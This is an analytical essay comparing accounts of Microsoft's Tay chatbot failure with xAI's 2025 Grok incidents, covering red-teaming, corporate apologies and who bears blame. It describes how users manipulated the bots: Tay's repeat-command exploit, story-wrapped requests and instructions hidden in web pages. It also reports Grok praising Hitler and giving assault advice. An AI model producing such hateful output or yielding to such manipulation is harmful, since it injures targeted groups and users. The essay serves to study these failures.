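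She also imagined dashboards showing how a corpus was changing from day to day, and a label in large type warning that a system was "not intended to run autonomously, please check every few weeks". Checking every few weeks would have been far too slow for Tay, since instructions for using the repeat command were on 4chan five minutes after a user stumbled on it. A dashboard would have helped only if somebody at Microsoft with the authority to switch Tay off had been watching it.

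Kazemi's suggestion that Tay explain how it had learned each phrase would have worked faster. He compared it with the video game Half-Life, whose enemies seem smarter because they shout what they are about to do. A note inside the post that a user had dictated the words would have made the cropped screenshots much less convincing, and the software could have written this note accurately. Text that a system composes itself would be harder to explain. Thrice Dotted warned that what such algorithms learn "isn't easily comprehensible to humans".

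### Asking what could possibly go wrong

At the roundtable, Sinders recalled an exercise in which Clay Shirky made students list the ways their own projects could fail or be misused. Kazemi said his engineering school had taught him half of this. Students there had to consider whether a device would work in cold weather or under a heavy load, but nobody taught them to think about its users, let alone the people near those users. Parrish raised the related question of who gets to be in the audience, and said that makers who never ask it end up building for people like themselves.

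In her later talk, Sinders framed this as quality assurance, the checks a company runs on a product before selling it. She argued that anything people can buy is a product, including software meant for other developers, and that its makers should consider how it might go wrong with any of its users. Her examples included an image search that returned very different people for "professional hair" and "unprofessional hair", and a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed the face of a white shop employee but not that of a Black colleague. In each case she asked who had tested the product and what the team looked like.

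These examples differ from Tay because nobody was attacking the camera. A more varied group of testers, using it as intended, would have found the fault within minutes. The same testers might have chatted with Tay without noticing a problem, because to find the repeat command, somebody had to be trying to make Tay say something vile.

Kazemi's advice to Microsoft, in the part of Jeong's article that Rosenberg quotes, has the same gap. He said the team should have "run a million iterations" of Tay, skimmed as many as possible and changed the design to get rid of what they disliked. This was feasible. Someone reading one post every five seconds gets through 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so 17 people could have read the equivalent of Tay's entire public output in a day. They would probably have found some blunders like the one about Gervais, but they would have found the dictation problem only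 if the simulated users tried to dictate.

Misuse testing fills this gap. Microsoft said it had stress-tested Tay, but AI developers in 2025 and 2026 use a method, usually called red-teaming, that is more systematic than Shirky's exercise or Kazemi's read-through. Employees and outside specialists play hostile users and try to extract abuse, dangerous instructions or private data, and other AI models generate far more attacks than people could write. Developers score the results, retrain the model or add safeguards, and run the attacks again. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on these attacks, so good tests also include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, on which Zo would have done badly.

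Such testing still begins with Shirky's question, because testers have to decide what to try. A team can discuss it in an hour, while a full programme of misuse testing can take weeks. For Tay, that hour might have been enough if one person had suggested that people would try to make the bot say what they wanted. But the discussion depends on who takes part. Sinders had spent months reading the forums where harassers made their plans, and most chatbot teams had nobody with that experience.

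Even thorough testing leaves some flaws for the public to find. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran his own bot, told Popular Science that people could make most reply bots produce incendiary posts and that the owner couldn't control it. Testing still makes this harder, and a trick that takes days of skilled work is much less dangerous than one anybody can copy from a forum post.

### A bot that does not know what it is saying

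Hammond thought all of this missed the main problem. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*, he reviewed the obvious repairs: a list of words to avoid, limits on learning from any one user, a ban on using new material in public, and a human moderator. He called them fine engineering but thought they would only have made Tay look smarter, because it "simply had no idea what it was saying".

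Hammond thought a bot needed only enough knowledge to recognise when somebody was playing with it, not an understanding of the whole world before its release. He performed improvised comedy, and every improviser knows how to respond when a drunk audience member shouts something obscene. Tay could have said that somebody was playing with it, and named the source of any new "fact" it repeated in public. Hammond guessed that the shame would have stopped even the worst attackers. That seems optimistic, because people on 4chan were already showing off what they had made Tay post.

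Hammond's objection is right about Tay, and it explains why the filters worked so badly. Quartz contrasts "We're all Jews here" with "They're all Jews here". A filter that uses a list of words has to block both sentences or neither.

It applies much less to the language models of 2026. They can usually tell those two sentences apart, respond kindly to someone bullied for being Muslim and recognise a request to repeat a Nazi slogan as bait. Hammond asked only for enough understanding to notice a trick, so it hardly matters here whether the models understand in some deeper sense. Most chatbots also no longer learn from users in the way Microsoft advertised. Developers finish training the model before release, and what one person types does not change the replies others get unless the company later trains a new version on it.

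But people still fool these models by wrapping a request in a story, spreading it over many messages or hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read. A model that understands abuse can also produce it if its makers set it up badly. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), praised Hitler in public replies, although it was far more capable than Tay. xAI said outdated instructions had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, and it removed those instructions.

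## How Microsoft's apology explains the same failure

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, published the company's own explanation on 25 March 2016, a day after Sinders's essay. His post of about 500 words, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, does not mention Sinders, so it is not a reply, but it discusses many of the same issues.

### Lee's account, claim by claim

Lee apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", which he said did not represent the company's values or "how we designed Tay". Sinders agreed that the racism was unintended. Lee's claim about the design is harder to accept, since Microsoft designed Tay to pick up strangers' language. He also promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could "better anticipate malicious intent", but the company accidentally put it back online five days later.

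Lee then explained where the idea for Tay came from. He wrote that XiaoIce had some 40 million users in China, twice the number of registered users that Neff and Nagy cite. Its success made Microsoft wonder whether a similar bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". Lee did not mention whether Microsoft also asked how Americans might abuse the bot, though a "radically different" setting was a good reason to ask.

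The apology's most revealing claims are about testing. According to Lee, Microsoft did "a lot of filtering", ran "extensive user studies with diverse user groups" and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". He gave no numbers and described no particular test, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the work was. But the stated aim explains much of the failure. A user who dictated a slur and saw Tay post it got exactly what he wanted. The slur hurt the people it was about, many of whom had never spoken to Tay. Tests of how much users enjoyed the conversation could have produced excellent results and missed this harm completely.

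Lee blamed the outcome on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. The abuse was partly coordinated, since people on 4chan shared instructions for using the repeat command, although a Twitter user had stumbled on the command first. But the command doesn't explain the offensive replies that nobody dictated, such as Tay's answer that the Holocaust "was made up".

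In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can use, so by using the word Lee conceded that something was wrong with Tay. He also admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack". A day earlier, Sinders had called the choice of Twitter "a large oversight". She was criticizing a decision Microsoft had made, whereas Lee meant that his team had prepared for other attacks but not this one.

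The responsibility Lee accepted was just as narrow. Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", which covers the failure to predict the attack but not the decision to put Tay on Twitter. Lee called Twitter the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users and didn't mention its record of harassment. Even so, he accepted more blame than Coca-Cola had in 2015, when it only complained about Gawker.

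Lee finished with a case for learning in public. AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions", he argued, so the challenges are as much social as technical. He said Microsoft could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", so it had to "iterate with many people and often in public forums", and do so "without offending people in the process". These aims conflict, because if a company has to make mistakes in public, some of them will offend people. Lee did not explain why the first ones had to happen on Twitter.

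Lee also left out most of what a reader would need to check his account, including the name of the repeat command, how Tay learned from users and an estimate of how much of the abuse came through the exploit. He wrote that Microsoft was still working on the flaw, and companies often withhold such details until they have made a repair. Withholding them protected very little here, because the instructions had been on 4chan since Wednesday afternoon.

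Lee also did not name anyone Tay had insulted. He did not mention Zoë Quinn, women, Black people or Jews in his post, or use the words "racist" or "harassment". Sinders mentioned both Quinn and the harassment of women in a four-sentence passage.

### One exploit or a whole class of behaviour

The table below compares the two accounts. Sinders's views on testing and next steps come from the April roundtable and her later talk, because the published quotations from her essay cover neither topic.

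| | Lee | Sinders |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A coordinated attack on one vulnerability | A bot that users could teach to be racist, placed on Twitter |
| What Microsoft could have foreseen | Many types of abuse, but it missed this one | Harassment, given Twitter's history |
| Who is responsible | Microsoft, for not foreseeing the attack | Microsoft, for the design |
| What testing should cover | Whether a wide range of users have a positive experience | What could go wrong with any user, including deliberate misuse |
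| What to do next | Repair the vulnerability and keep learning in public, with caution | Study the corpus and the setting, and show people how the bot learned what it says |

Lee and Sinders both hold Microsoft at least partly responsible, and both think a chatbot's makers have to deal with how people behave as well as with code. Neither wants developers to stop building bots that learn from the public.

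The main difference is that Lee describes one missed exploit, while Sinders describes a class of behaviour that any public bot should expect. If Lee was right, Microsoft could have removed the command, tested the repair and relaunched Tay. That would not have been enough if Sinders was right, because hostile users would soon have found another way to use Tay against people as long as it answered anyone in public and learned its language from them.

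Lee's account is stronger in the number of posts it explains, because users dictated a large share of the worst ones, and disabling the repeat command would have prevented those. But he also apologised for Tay's "words and images", and as far as anyone has documented, the repeat command produced only text. The picture of Hitler labelled "swag" came from Tay's photograph game, so there were at least two ways to misuse Tay.

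Microsoft's later conduct also fits Sinders's account better. The company built its next English-language bot, Zo, to avoid politics and religion, though Zo did not always do so. This precaution addressed a broad class of trouble and restricted the bot more than would have been necessary if the only problem had been a single command.

### How others assigned blame

Most news stories that assigned blame blamed the users. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, analysed 56 stories from 13 online newspapers. The sample included general newspapers widely read in Spain, The Guardian, The New York Times and three technology sites. Three coders sorted the stories by frame, meaning the angle from which a story presents an event, and recorded whom each one blamed and whom it treated as harmed. The coders agreed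 closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

About half the stories were mainly about who was responsible. Twitter users were the culprits in 40% of the sample (about 22 stories) and Microsoft in 17% (about 10). A third of the stories described an orchestrated attack, while 14% attributed the failure to Tay's machine-learning code. A third presented Tay as the victim, in some cases as a "baby robot" that users had abused. Only 12%, about seven stories, described women or the ethnic and religious groups Tay had insulted as victims.

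Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the media adopted Microsoft's version of events. The coverage does resemble Lee's account, but that does not show that reporters got the idea from him, since some had found the 4chan threads before he published anything. One article of 24 March, which Neff and Nagy quote, described how people on 4chan and 8chan shared the repeat trick, but still concluded that "this is on Microsoft too". The three researchers also give their sample's period as April to November 2016, which, taken literally, leaves out the week when Microsoft launched and withdrew Tay. Their better evidence of the company's influence is that 21% of the stories repeated lines from a conference speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

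In their own answer, they separate responsibility from accountability, which they define as the duty to explain and justify what happened and to prevent it from happening again. They argue that everyone involved, including the people who wrote to Tay, shares responsibility for its behaviour. In their view, only Microsoft is accountable for what Tay posted, and users are accountable for their own messages.

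This division works well for text that Tay composed but badly for dictation, where Tay posted the user's own words. Someone who dictated an insult about Quinn should answer for writing it, and Microsoft for publishing it. The distinction is still useful for judging Lee's post, because he readily accepted responsibility but gave very little of the explanation that accountability requires.

Neff and Nagy were less interested in blame and argue that users and bot produced Tay's behaviour together, which they call "symbiotic agency". The idea builds on psychologist Albert Bandura's "proxy agency", in which people get what they want by having somebody else act for them. Tay's users similarly acted through the bot, while the bot depended on them for material. Similar code had worked well in China, so Neff and Nagy think neither the software nor the people can explain the result alone.

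They also read 1,000 posts about Tay, each written by a different Twitter user between 23 March and 6 April. Some people saw Tay as an innocent that humanity had corrupted, and others as an early sign of machines getting out of control. One asked why Microsoft should apologise at all, since it had only held up a mirror. Both views of Tay make it easy to forget that Microsoft had decided what to build and where to release it.

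Neff and Nagy's theory describes dictation well. The user supplied the words, and Tay supplied a famous name and a large audience. But the fact that two parties produced something together does not settle who should answer for it. Microsoft decided how people could interact with Tay and could switch it off, whereas each user controlled only what they typed. Neff and Nagy list candidates for blame, from the coders to "particular Internet pranksters", without choosing among them. They are also a little unfair to Lee when they say he blamed users, because he named users as the attackers but accepted responsibility on Microsoft's behalf.

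The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, gave Microsoft more credit. She thought the company "certainly should have known better", since other bot makers already worked to a higher standard, but she praised it for taking responsibility for the mistake. She contrasted this with Tony Veale, a fellow academic who had insisted he was not responsible for his Twitter bots.

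Bryson was answering Alex Champandard, who had argued that nobody blames Photoshop for the pictures people make with it. She replied that Photoshop is a tool for making things, while Tay was something Microsoft had made. If Tay had been a kit for building bots and 4% of its users had built abusive ones, people might condemn those users, though they might still want to regulate the kit. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft invited the public to talk to, which made it strictly Microsoft's responsibility.

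Bryson's argument is hardest to apply to dictation, because someone who types a sentence for Tay to repeat is using it much like a tool. Her conclusion still holds, since Tay published its users' sentences under Microsoft's name, which Photoshop does not do with its users' pictures. Her argument makes Microsoft responsible for everything Tay posted, but in the passage she praised, Lee accepts responsibility only for missing one attack.

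### xAI's explanation of Grok in July 2025

xAI faced the same question nine years later, after Grok's posts of 8 July 2025. Besides praising Hitler, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and gave advice on breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. The company apologised at the end of that week.

xAI (2025) traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update added a set of old instructions to the text that tells Grok how to behave. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, so the stated duration of 16 hours is consistent with its own timeline. Its engineers ran experiments to find out which instructions had done the damage, and identified three lines. These told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should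 reply "just like a human". Grok then matched hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused to go along with them. It had not learned from users in the way Microsoft advertised for Tay, but the effect on a reader was similar.

xAI's explanation is much fuller than Lee's. xAI gave times and quoted the instructions, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it said it would publish the new ones. It disclosed no more about testing than Microsoft did. xAI said it had red-teamed Grok before release but gave no results, and Nolan (2025) reported that it released its next model, Grok 4, without the industry-standard safety report.

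In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple" and that the company did not view harmful biases "as features", according to Jewish Insider's *Grok’s antisemitic rants the result of ‘unintended update,’ company says*. The bug may well have been an accident, but it revived instructions that somebody at xAI had once written for Grok to follow.

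The timing is a bigger problem for xAI's account. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, before the faulty update, xAI had deliberately told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By Sunday 6 July Grok was already repeating an antisemitic trope about Jewish executives in Hollywood, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, and an update on Monday night cannot have caused that. The Sunday post was much milder than Tuesday's, so the update probably made Grok a great deal worse, but it was not the whole cause.

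Czopek describes how an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions in February 2025 so that it ignored sources accusing Elon Musk of spreading misinformation. In May, another change made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. xAI called the May change unauthorised and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the instructions without review. Less than two months later, an update added a set of instructions by mistake. These may have been separate faults, but a company that keeps having faults of this kind has a design failure in how it checks changes.

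On 21 July, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives made a similar argument in a letter to Musk, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They described a pattern and "clear and significant gaps" in xAI's pre-release review, and asked whether xAI planned any version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Users did goad it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts getting it to recommend a second Holocaust. But a chatbot's makers can change how readily it complies.

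The problems continued after xAI removed the old instructions. On 15 July, xAI said that Grok 4 had searched the web when people asked for its surname and had picked up the "MechaHitler" joke from the results (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company adjusted the instructions again.

The dispute over whether users or makers are to blame has since reached the courts, over a different kind of harm. In January 2026, after an outcry about sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, including minors, X blamed the users who had requested them and offered no apology, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). By July xAI was suing a man it accused of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. It was also facing other suits based on the opposite view of who was to blame, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a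 user tests who is responsible*.

In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed their own suits, Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. They allege that Grok had a mode built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). This accusation is more serious than the one Sinders made against Microsoft, since she never suggested that the company wanted what Tay produced.
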